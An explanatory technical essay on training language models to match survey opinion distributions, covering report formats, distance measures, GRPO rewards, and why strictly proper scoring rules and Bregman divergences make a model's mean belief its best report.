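# Do distribution-matching rewards make a model report its true beliefs about group opinion?

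## How models are trained to represent a group's opinions

Researchers train large language models to predict or imitate how groups of people answer survey questions, and they score a model by how close its answers come to the group's. For example, the World Values Survey, which polls people in 66 countries, asks "How interested would you say you are in politics?" In Andorra, 15.16% of respondents answered "very interested", 29.02% "somewhat interested", 28.31% "not very interested" and 27.51% "not at all interested". A model that always picked the most popular option would disagree with about seven in ten of these respondents. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on other questions from the same survey. Each prompt asks how someone from a named country would answer, and the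 model learns to reproduce the share of respondents who chose each option.

A group distribution is the share of the group's members who would choose each answer. No one can observe it directly because a survey reaches only some members. The model's report, the distribution it puts forward, is therefore compared with a target, usually the histogram of the survey responses.

Distributional alignment is the match between a model's report and the group distribution. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measures it as the gap between the two, averaged over groups and questions. Other papers measure the gap differently, so a model that counts as well aligned in one paper may not in another.

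Much of the interest comes from survey research, because surveys are slow and expensive. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model that predicts responses could help researchers design surveys, but they do not propose replacing respondents. Researchers could run a pilot on the model, decide which subpopulations to over-sample, and test their analysis before interviewing anyone. In *SimBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) mention the more ambitious use of replacing some human studies with simulations.

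The other use is pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people who disagree with one another. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if its distribution over answers matches that of a target population. It distinguishes such a model from one that presents every reasonable view in its reply and from one that a user can steer toward a chosen perspective.

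Without special training, a model can badly misrepresent a group's opinions. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues asked a chat model whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among human respondents, 41.2% chose it in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia.

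### Three ways to report a distribution

Suppose a survey question has two options, agree and disagree, and a model's information about some group gives an average estimate of 36% agreement. There are three ways to get that estimate from the model.

The plainest is to ask for percentages. The model writes "agree 36%, disagree 64%", often in a fixed format that a program can read.

A researcher can also use the model's token probabilities instead of its text. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the prompt ends where the answer letter belongs, the probabilities of "A" and "B", rescaled to add up to one, are a distribution over the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses this method.

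The model can instead play a respondent. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, had a model answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, giving one option letter. The model's report is the distribution of many such answers, not any single answer, and about 36 in every 100 should be "agree". Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, call this emulation, and call stating percentages estimation.

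Sampling single answers repeatedly takes more queries than asking a model to state the distribution, and it gives a coarser estimate. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated each request for a single answer twenty times, for 33,600 queries in total, whereas the stated format needed one request per question and demographic group. Twenty answers can also only give shares in steps of five percentage points, so they cannot produce a share of 36%. Meister and colleagues had the model write 30 answers in a single response. They calculated that even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the sample is so small.

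The answer format changes the result considerably. On that same scale, Meister and colleagues found GPT-4 0.229 away from the human answers when it stated percentages, 0.278 away when it wrote the string, and 0.550 away when they read its token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, scored 0.363. The format can also change which answer comes out as most popular. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) found that stated percentages and token probabilities gave different top answers on 37% of World Values Survey questions, averaged over three models. A score therefore describes a model together with a format, and a paper that names only the model leaves out information needed to interpret the score.

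The formats also call for different training. Token probabilities are the easy case. They vary smoothly with the model's parameters, so a developer can write down the gap between them and the survey's shares as a loss, an error to minimise, and reduce it by ordinary supervised learning. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both do this. So do Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, whose model first produces a token for an opinion and then writes a reply that expresses it. (They call that opinion a "belief". It is the view of one imagined member of the group, and has nothing to do with the model's own estimate of how many members hold it.)

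When a model answers in the role of a respondent, the training method depends on whether it reasons in text first. If it replies with a bare letter, its token probabilities are the distribution of its replies, and the supervised loss still works. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that supervised training for sampling from a described distribution damaged the model's general abilities. If the model reasons before it answers, the supervised loss no longer works, because the probability of "agree" is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could end in "agree", far too many to add up. Trainers can only draw answers and reward them, which is reinforcement learning.

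Rewarding a model for stating percentages close to the survey's also requires reinforcement learning. A model can be trained to reproduce the survey's numbers exactly, but that loss is computed on tokens and doesn't measure how far apart two numbers are. If the survey figure is 36%, the loss can penalize an answer of 35% as much as one of 90%. To reward closeness, the trainer has to let the model finish its text, then read the number and score it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this for a related task, in which a model answers a question and states how confident it is.

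### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

This work repeatedly uses two datasets, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names as the widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment.

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, each of which surveyed thousands of people. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, on subjects from guns to personal relationships, and gives the share of the US public, and of 60 demographic groups within it, that chose each answer. To calculate a group's distribution, they count each respondent's one choice, using Pew's weights to correct for people the sample over- or under-represents. They leave out refusals and compare them separately.

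Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA to compare countries. Its 2,556 questions come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys (2,203) and the World Values Survey (353). For each question, a country's distribution is the share of its respondents who picked each option.

Two teams training on the same survey can use somewhat different target histograms in their rewards, depending on choices such as whether to weight the responses. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, train on OpinionQA with unweighted counts and note that their targets describe the panel's members rather than the US population.

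Santurkar and colleagues offered their dataset as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", because an exact match with the US public may be undesirable in some applications.

### The measures in use

There is no agreed way to measure how far a model's report is from its target. To compare the candidate measures, suppose 36% of survey respondents agree and the model reports 50%.

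Total variation is half the sum of the gaps between the two distributions on each option. It ranges from 0 to 1, and here it is 0.14. Arabi and colleagues use it to judge their results. Hu and colleagues convert it into a score on which 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every option an equal share.

Squared distance squares the gaps before adding them, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

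Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, measures the least movement of probability between options, counting both how much moves and how far, that turns the report into the target. It is meant for options with an order. Santurkar and colleagues chose it with cases like this in mind: everyone in the group answers "a great deal", one model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "not at all". Total variation is the same for both models, but Wasserstein distance is much smaller for the first. *Population Fidelity* (2026) uses a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

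Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, across answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the target and reported probabilities. Forward KL weights this average by the target distribution, and reverse KL weights it by the reported one. Forward KL grows without limit as the reported probability of an answer that people do give approaches zero. Suh and colleagues chose it because this pushes a model to cover every answer that is common in the data.

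Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, then averages the results. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) prefers the distance to KL because it is symmetric and cannot exceed 1. Yao and colleagues use the abbreviation JSD for the distance, while Cao and colleagues use it for the divergence, so their figures are not directly comparable. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on Asian opinion surveys, uses both the divergence and Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities.

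| Work | How the model reports | Measure in training | Measure in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues (OpinionQA) | token probabilities | none | Wasserstein |
| Durmus and colleagues (GlobalOpinionQA) | token probabilities | none | Jensen–Shannon distance |
| Meister and colleagues | token probabilities, string of answers, stated percentages | none | total variation |
| Hu and colleagues (SimBench) | token probabilities or stated percentages | none | total variation, relative to equal shares |
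| Grief-Albert and colleagues | repeated answers, stated percentages | none | total variation, Wasserstein |
| *Population Fidelity* | token probabilities, repeated answers | none | Wasserstein, rescaled |
| *Mind the Gap* | model's internal likelihoods | none | Jensen–Shannon divergence, Hellinger |
| Yao and colleagues | token probabilities | KL, written with the model first | Jensen–Shannon distance |
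| Suh and colleagues | token probabilities | forward KL | Wasserstein |
| Cao and colleagues | token probabilities | forward KL | Jensen–Shannon divergence, Wasserstein |
| Arabi and colleagues | repeated answers | squared distance | total variation |
| Gao and colleagues | repeated answers | squared distance | squared distance |
| Ma and colleagues | repeated answers | gaps between answer frequencies | Jensen–Shannon divergence |

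Of the six papers here that train a model, all but Gao and colleagues' evaluate it with a different measure from the one they train on. This mismatch does little harm as long as the evaluation measure is used only to grade finished reports. It matters when a developer uses a familiar evaluation measure as the reward, because the reward determines which reports the model learns to give.

### Policy, reward and GRPO

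In reinforcement learning, the model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a prompt. A reward is a number that the trainer assigns to an output. Training changes the policy so that its samples "have high reward on average" (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026).

Most of the reinforcement learning in this field uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO draws several outputs for the same prompt. The literature calls these outputs a group, but "sample batch" avoids confusion with a group of people. GRPO scores each output and subtracts the batch's average score to get the output's advantage. It then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods trained a second network to predict the expected reward.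 GRPO uses the batch average instead, which saves the memory that the second network would need, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Suppose 40% of survey respondents agree with a statement, and the reward is minus the squared gap, in percentage points, between the model's answer and that figure. If four sampled answers are 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, their rewards are −400, −100, 0 and −400, which average −225. Subtracting this average from each reward gives advantages of −175, +125, +225 and −175. After the update, the model answers 30% and 40% more often, and 20% and 60% less often. The original algorithm also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the batch's rewards, but Arabi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both omit this step.

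Stated percentages suit this scheme because each output contains a whole distribution and can be scored separately. A single "agree" from an imagined respondent contains no distribution to compare with the survey. Arabi and colleagues point out that if the trainer scores the whole batch on its match with the survey and gives every answer that score, each answer's score equals the average, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Training on repeated answers therefore needs a reward that can differ between answers.

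### Scoring rules and honest forecasts

Weather forecasting raises the same question as distribution-matching rewards, which is whether the reward makes it best to report what one believes. Suppose a forecaster who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow has to announce a number, and an employer wants to pay for good forecasts. The employer can set the pay with a scoring rule, a function that gives a reward for a reported distribution once the outcome is known.

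Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the actual outcome rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Reporting 70% scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.58. Reporting 100% scores 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.7.

If the employer instead charges a penalty equal to the squared gap between the announcement and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, honestly announcing 70% gives the lowest average penalty, 0.21. Announcing a cautious 50% gives 0.25, and announcing 100% gives 0.30.

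A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's belief maximises the expected reward, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) takes essentially this definition from a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery. A reward is improper if some report other than the belief has a higher expected value, as with the employer's first rule. Proper rules that are not strictly proper also exist. Pay a fixed bonus whenever the announcement was on the right side of 50%, and 70% is a best report, but so are 51% and 99%. The forecaster has no reason to lie and no reason to be exact. (Some papers, *Beyond Binary Rewards* among them, treat the score as a penalty and ask for the lowest expected value, which comes to the same thing.)

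This does not require a model to deliberate like a forecaster. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) describes a class of problems that a model cannot tell apart and must therefore answer with the same distribution. The right answer is A in 70% of them and B in 30%. The expected reward is the average over that class, and training moves the model toward the distribution with the highest average. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, that distribution is 70% A and 30% B.

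Propriety concerns whether a report matches the forecaster's belief, which may itself be wrong. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who has misread the charts will honestly report the wrong number. The distances described above instead measure how close a report is to the truth. Each is zero when the report equals the target and positive otherwise, so a model that knew the target could do no better than to report it. But the model has to report before it sees the target, and it usually has to consider several possible targets.

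In the earlier question with two options, suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to 20% agreement and 0.4 to 60% agreement, which gives an average estimate of 36%. With two options, total variation is the gap between the reported and actual shares who agree. A report of 36% misses by 16 or 24 points, for an average of 19.2. A report of 20% is either exactly right or misses by 40 points, for an average of 16. A reward for low total variation therefore favours a report of 20%, although the model's own estimate is 36%. Penalising the squared gap instead favours 36%, which has an average penalty of 384, compared with 640 for 20%.

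## What a true belief about group opinion is

The policy in this example does not know the group distribution, so its belief has two levels. Each possibility, 20% or 60% agreement, is a distribution over answers, and the policy assigns probability 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to the second. The report has only one level because, in any format, it is a single set of shares that add up to 100%.

People hold beliefs of this kind too. In *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021) asked respondents what share of the popular vote Donald Trump would win in 2020. Respondents expected 48%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. Republicans expected a larger share than Democrats (52% against 44%) and were less sure of it (a standard deviation of 8.1 points against 4.6). Leemann and colleagues point out that most survey questions measure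 only the expected value, not the uncertainty around it.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's knowledge by which inputs it can tell apart. By that definition, the policy holds the belief in the example if it can't distinguish among many survey questions, of which 60% have 20% agreement and the other 40% have 60% agreement. This definition leaves open whether the policy also stores such a spread internally.

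### Disagreement within the group and ignorance about it

Very different beliefs can have the same average. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that looks at an X-ray and puts the chance that the bone needs a cast at 50%. The scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly, or the answer may be obvious to any doctor but not to the model. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge, epistemic. With opinion surveys, the aleatoric part is disagreement among the group's members and the epistemic part is the policy's ignorance about the group. More data about the group can reduce the ignorance but not the disagreement.

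In the running example, the policy's uncertainty about one random member's answer comes from both disagreement within the group and uncertainty about the group's true share. If "agree" counts as 1 and "disagree" as 0, the policy's variance for that answer is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.2304. Given the true share, the variance would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which average 0.192 when weighted by the policy's probabilities for the two shares. The difference, 0.0384, is the variance of the share, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 19.6 percentage points. Disagreement within the group therefore accounts for five-sixths of the variance, and uncertainty about the share accounts for one-sixth. Ahdritz and colleagues make the same split using entropy, another measure of spread.

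A single reported distribution doesn't show this split. Liu and colleagues asked the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct for percentages without steering it toward any country, then compared them with the answers of 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, because its answers fall almost evenly across the options. A model could report a nearly even distribution while knowing nothing about Mongolia.

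Sampling a model repeatedly doesn't reliably show how people are split either, unless training has made the variety in its answers reflect human disagreement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gave models scenarios that call for choosing an action. Where people were split about evenly, repeated samples from a single model still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average.

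### The case for the mean

The policy's average estimate of 36% is its mean belief: the average of the possible group distributions, weighted by the probability of each.

It is also the policy's probability that a randomly drawn member agrees. If each of 100 draws first selects one of the two possibilities at random, weighted by the policy's beliefs, and then selects a random member, about 60 draws come from a group with 20% agreement and yield 12 "agree" answers. The other 40 come from a group with 60% agreement and yield 24, for a total of 36.

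If the policy has to answer as a random member of the group, it should say "agree" 36% of the time, the only rate that matches its belief about such a person. A strictly proper scoring rule also rewards reporting the mean if the outcome is one respondent's answer, because the policy assigns probability 0.36 to that answer being "agree".

A reward based on one respondent's answer can't elicit any more of the belief than this. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) proves that a reward based on a single sample can elicit only a function of the forecaster's distribution for that sample. The policy in the example and a policy that is certain the share is 36% both give a random member a 36% chance of agreeing, so any given report has the same expected reward under both beliefs.

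The mean is also practical to use because it is always a valid distribution, however many options the question has, and because a group's mean is the weighted average of its subgroups' means. For example, if a group is half women and half men, the mean belief for the whole group is halfway between the mean beliefs for women and for men.

### The case against it

One objection is that the policy assigns all its probability to either 20% or 60% of the group agreeing, so by its own beliefs, a report of 36% is certain to misstate the share who agree.

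The mean also tends to overstate disagreement. Suppose a policy is certain that a small religious community is unanimous on some question, but assigns equal probability to everyone agreeing and everyone disagreeing. Its mean belief is 50% agree and 50% disagree, which describes an evenly split community. The problem is milder in the running example, where the mean belief has a variance of 0.2304 and the policy's expected value for the group's own variance is 0.192. A developer who treats many such reports as descriptions of groups will, on average, see more disagreement than exists.

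The mean also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Frongillo and colleagues imagine asking Bob and Carol about the bias of a coin. Bob says the coin is fair. He may have seen no flips, or he may have seen 1,000 and be practically certain. Anyone who wants to combine his estimate with Carol's needs to know which is true.

These are good reasons not to treat 36% as a description of the group. They are much weaker reasons to reject it as the probability that a random member agrees, which is what a policy playing a respondent has to estimate.

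### The most likely share, the median and the whole spread

The policy could instead report the distribution it finds most likely, with 20% agreement. That report has a 60% chance of being exactly right, whereas the mean has no chance. But it ignores the other possibility, and a small change in belief can change it sharply. If the probability of 20% agreement fell from 0.51 to 0.49, the report would jump from 20% to 60%, while the mean would move only from 39.6% to 40.4%.

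There is also no scoring function that makes the most likely value the best report for every belief spread smoothly over all possible shares. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) builds on an earlier proof of this result. Scoring functions that reward reporting the mean or the median do exist.

The median is the share with half the probability on either side. Here it is again 20%, because more than half of the probability is there. It doesn't reflect how far away the other possibility is, so it would still be 20% if that possibility were 95% agreement instead of 60%. With more than two options, the medians may not form a distribution. Suppose a question has three options, and the policy assigns a one-third probability to the group unanimously choosing each one. The median share of every option is then zero.

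Whether a policy that reports 20% is being dishonest depends on what the number is supposed to be. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) argues that asking for a "best prediction" is meaningless until the forecaster knows how it will be scored or which quantity to report. He simulates 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knows how the price arises always reports its true mean, and a pessimist always reports 0.05. The statistician has a much lower squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The median minimizes expected absolute error, and when a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge reports the median instead, the absolute error falls to 0.86.

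Gneiting recommends either disclosing the scoring function in advance or naming the quantity to be reported and using a function that rewards it. Naming the quantity in a prompt is not enough when a model is being trained, because the reward shapes what the model reports. If the prompt asks for the probability that a member agrees but the reward favours the median, training pushes the model toward reporting the median, 20%, which users will read as a probability.

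The remaining candidate is the whole spread of possible group opinions, such as "20% agreement with probability 0.6, 60% agreement with probability 0.4". It leaves out nothing, but it isn't a single distribution over answers, so a trainer can't directly compute its distance from a survey histogram. It is also harder to produce. For a question with four options, the policy would have to describe a distribution over sets of four shares. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to draw out experts' beliefs, lists having to state a full distribution at once as a drawback of scoring rules.

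### When propriety matters

Suppose the policy is certain that 36% of the group agrees, the true figure is 36%, and the survey reaches every member. The policy then knows the target, so total variation, squared distance and KL divergence all give their highest reward to the same report, and the trainer doesn't need to ask whether the reward is proper. Similarly, in statistics, minimising any divergence leads to the true distribution as the data grow without limit, provided the family of models contains that distribution (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018, *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*).

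That changes when the policy is uncertain. In the running example, the best report is 20% under total variation and 36% under squared distance, even if the survey is exact. Which feature of its belief the policy should report therefore depends on the distance.

A small survey causes the same problem even when the policy's belief about the group is exactly right. Suppose 36% of the group agrees, the policy is certain of this, and the survey reaches one person. The target will then be either 0% or 100%. Under total variation, a report of 36% misses by 64 points with probability 0.36 and by 36 points with probability 0.64, for an average of 46.08 points. A report of 0% misses by 100 points with probability 0.36 and is otherwise exact, for an average of 36 points. The reward therefore favours reporting that nobody agrees. Surveying more people weakens this effect.

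Propriety matters only in these last two situations, where the policy can't predict the target exactly. In practice they often occur together. A policy that trains on the same question many times may memorise its histogram, including the sampling error, and then almost any distance will reward repeating it. But such a model is trained in order to answer new questions, and on those it is uncertain about the target again.

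### Eliciting the whole belief

A reward can elicit the full two-level belief, but not by scoring it against one respondent per question. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) consider losses that compare a stated distribution over distributions with a single outcome. They prove that no such loss is proper if it meets certain conditions, which they argue a sensible loss would meet. They explain that a forecast about distributions would have to be compared with observed distributions, and they think such data cannot exist even in principle, because the true distribution for a given input is constant.

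For opinion surveys this seems too pessimistic. A random sample of 2,000 people measures a 36% share with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which comes close to observing the distribution. The share may well be constant, but the policy can still be uncertain about it, and a scoring rule needs only one outcome per forecast. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) makes a related point in reply to Bengs and colleagues, that a model can faithfully learn a distribution over distributions if the trainer can construct a reasonable target distribution of this kind.

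Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, scored people this way. They filled a bingo cage with 100 red and white balls in a proportion nobody in the audience knew, spun it briefly in view of the participants, and asked them to spread 100 tokens over ten ranges for the percentage of red balls. The score was twice the fraction of tokens on the correct range, minus the sum of the squared fractions on all ten. Participants maximize their expected score by placing tokens in proportion to their beliefs.

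Across 126 participants, the average stated belief was 96% of the true average, a difference that could be due to chance. In one session, 11% of the balls in the cage were red, but the stated beliefs of participants paid directly in money averaged 25%, or 16% without three people who seemed confused. Researchers could check only the averages, because no one knows what spread each participant really had in mind.

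The same rule works on the running example. If the policy puts 60% of its tokens on the range containing 20% and 40% on the range containing 60%, it scores 0.68 if the group's share is 20% and 0.28 if it is 60%, for an expected score of 0.52. Putting everything on the range containing 20% has an expected score of 0.2. The mean belief, 36%, was the best report about one member's answer, but putting everything on the range containing it scores −1 either way, the lowest possible score for a report about the group's share.

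Ranges give no credit for a near miss, but the continuous ranked probability score does. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe it as the most popular rule in meteorology for quantities such as temperature. For every possible threshold, it takes the stated probability that the share is at or below that threshold, subtracts 1 if that turned out to be true or 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The penalty is the sum of these squares over all thresholds. The policy's honest two-part forecast has an expected penalty of 9.6 percentage points, against 16 for claiming certainty about 20% and 19.2 for claiming certainty about 36%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, generalize the rule to the energy score, which can handle several shares at once.

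A trainer can also use pairs of respondents to learn how spread out a policy's belief about the group is. Frongillo and colleagues ask for the probability of each answer and the probability that two randomly drawn answers match. A policy certain of 36% agreement would put the chance of a match at 0.5392. The policy in the example would put it at 0.616, because a group with 20% agreement produces many matching pairs. Half the difference, 0.0384, is the variance of the share under the example policy's belief.

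Johnson and colleagues apply the same idea in training. Their model predicts one person's answer, then a second person's answer given the first. In the running example, a first "agree" makes the 60% group more likely and raises the probability of a second "agree" from 36% to 46.7%. If a policy had no uncertainty about the share, this probability would stay the same. On images that people label differently, the method estimated the model's ignorance better than various existing techniques.

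Two answers per question aren't enough to distinguish the two-part belief from a smooth one with the same mean and variance. Ahdritz and colleagues show that each additional answer lets the model estimate one more moment of the belief, such as its skew, and that the estimate approaches the full belief as the number of answers grows.

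## Rewards under which the true belief is the best report

In the running example, the policy's mean belief, 36%, is the best report when the reward penalises the squared gap, but not when it penalises total variation. The squared-gap penalty belongs to a large family of rewards under which the mean belief is always the best report. An exact description of the whole family comes from work on a simpler problem, in which a forecaster reports probabilities and then sees a single outcome.

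According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. John McCarthy stated the idea of propriety clearly in 1956 and characterised the rules that have it. Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave it a rigorous and more general form.

### Tangents to a convex curve

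When there are two options, a graph can show the theorem. The horizontal axis is the probability of "agree", from 0 to 1, and above it is any curve that bends upward throughout, like the cross-section of a bowl. Such a curve is strictly convex, meaning a straight line joining any two of its points lies above the curve between them.

The reward for a report depends on the tangent, the straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability. The reward is the tangent's height at the right edge if the respondent agrees and at the left edge if the respondent disagrees. If G is the curve, G′ is its slope and r is the report, these two rewards are G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and G(r) − rG′(r), respectively.

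A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when some strictly convex curve produces its rewards in this way. (The theorem assumes finite rewards, except that an answer may earn minus infinity if the report gave it zero probability.)

With rewards built from tangents, the true belief is the best report. Suppose the policy believes that a respondent will agree with probability p, and reports r. Its expected reward is p times the height of the tangent at r at the right edge, plus 1 − p times that tangent's height at the left edge. Because the tangent is straight, this weighted average is its height at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at r, so the expected reward equals the curve's height at p if r equals p and is lower otherwise.

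Under the reward given by the curve G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², a policy that believes the respondent has a 36% chance of agreeing and reports 36% earns 0.1808 if the respondent agrees and 0.7408 if the respondent disagrees. Its expected reward is 0.5392, the height of the curve at 36%. If it reports 20% instead, it earns −0.28 if the respondent agrees and 0.92 if the respondent disagrees, so its expected reward is 0.488.

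Conversely, under any strictly proper rule, the expected rewards are tangents to a strictly convex curve. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in p, and the honest report's line is the highest at each p. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, and this one is strictly convex because each line meets it only where p equals its report.

The same picture shows why forecasters exaggerate when their reward is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, honest reports have an expected reward of p² + (1 − p)². This is the same convex curve as above, but the lines are not tangent to it. The line for a report of 100% rises from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. At a belief of 70%, the line is at 0.7 and the curve is at 0.58, so a forecaster with that belief expects a higher reward for reporting 100% than for reporting 70%.

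A fixed bonus for being on the correct side of 50% is proper but not strictly proper. Its curve is V-shaped, and all reports above 50% share the line along the right-hand side of the V, so they all earn the same.

With more than two options, the curve becomes a surface and the tangent becomes a plane, but the proof is the same. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the reward for each answer as the height of the tangent plane at the point where that answer has probability 1.

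### The cost of a wrong report

In the example above, reporting 20% while believing 36% lowers the expected reward from 0.5392 to 0.488. The loss, 0.0512, is the vertical gap at 36% between the curve and the tangent drawn at 20%. This gap is the rule's score divergence, which for a belief p and a report r equals G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r).

For a smooth curve, this expression is called a Bregman divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and, if the curve is strictly convex, positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions usually changes its value, because the tangent touches the curve at the report and the gap is measured at the belief.

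A trainer can use a Bregman divergence to compare a report with a whole survey. Suppose a share t of the respondents agree. If the trainer scores the report against each respondent with the corresponding proper scoring rule, the average score is a term that depends only on t, minus the divergence from t to the report. The policy can't change the first term, so penalising the divergence from the survey's histogram creates the same incentive as scoring the report against every respondent.

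*Proper Scoring and Sufficiency* (Harremoës, 2015) also proves the converse. One person's answer is a histogram with 100% on a single option. Under any proper rule with a smooth curve, the penalty is the Bregman divergence from that histogram to the report, plus an amount that depends only on the answer.

### Why the best report is the mean belief

A policy that is unsure about the group faces several possible targets. For Bregman divergences, the policy's best report is the average of those targets. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, points out that the difference between two reports' divergences from the same target is linear in that target. The expected difference over all possible targets is therefore the difference at the average target, so the policy can choose its report as if the average target were certain to occur.

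Harremoës's paper also contains an identity that shows what the policy loses by reporting something else. The expected divergence from the possible targets to a report has two parts:

- the expected divergence from the possible targets to their mean;
- the divergence from that mean to the report.

In the running example, the expected squared gap for a report of 20% was 640 squared percentage points. Of this, 384 comes from the policy's uncertainty about the group, and no report can reduce this part. The other 256 is the square of the 16-point difference between the report and the mean belief.

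So every strictly convex curve gives a penalty that is lowest at the mean belief. Banerjee, Guo and Wang proved in *On the optimality of conditional expectation as a Bregman predictor* (2005) that, under mild conditions, no other penalties have this property. If the expected loss is lowest at the mean for every random quantity, the loss is a Bregman divergence. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) traces this characterisation to Savage's 1971 work and a later paper by Gneiting.

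A developer should therefore check whether the penalty in a distance-matching reward is a strict Bregman divergence from the survey's histogram to the report. To the policy, the histogram is a random quantity whose mean is the policy's mean belief. If the penalty is a strict Bregman divergence, reporting that mean is best, whatever the size or shape of the policy's uncertainty. Otherwise, under the theorem's conditions, there is some belief for which another report does at least as well as the mean.

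A reward outside the family can give the right incentive on many questions and the wrong one on others, depending on the policy's beliefs. For example, if the policy's uncertainty is spread evenly on both sides of 36%, its mean and median are both 36%, so a penalty on the absolute gap would also favour 36%. The developer would have to know the policy's beliefs to tell on which questions the incentive is right.

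### The log score and forward KL

The logarithmic score, or log score, sets the reward to the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the observed answer. If a report gives agreement a probability of 36%, the reward is ln 0.36, or −1.02, when the respondent agrees and ln 0.64, or −0.45, when the respondent disagrees.

If the policy believes p and reports r, its expected reward is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this expression with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r equals p. The expected reward for an honest report is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the rule's convex curve. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the score divergence:

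p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

With more options, this loss, called forward KL, has one such term for each. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both train on it, so their loss favours reporting the mean belief. Ordinary language-model training also uses the log score, with the next token as the observed outcome.

In the running example, a report of 36% has a forward KL of 0.061 if the group's share is 20% and 0.118 if it is 60%, so its expected penalty is 0.084. A report of 20% has a forward KL of 0 in the first case and 0.382 in the second, so its expected penalty is 0.153.

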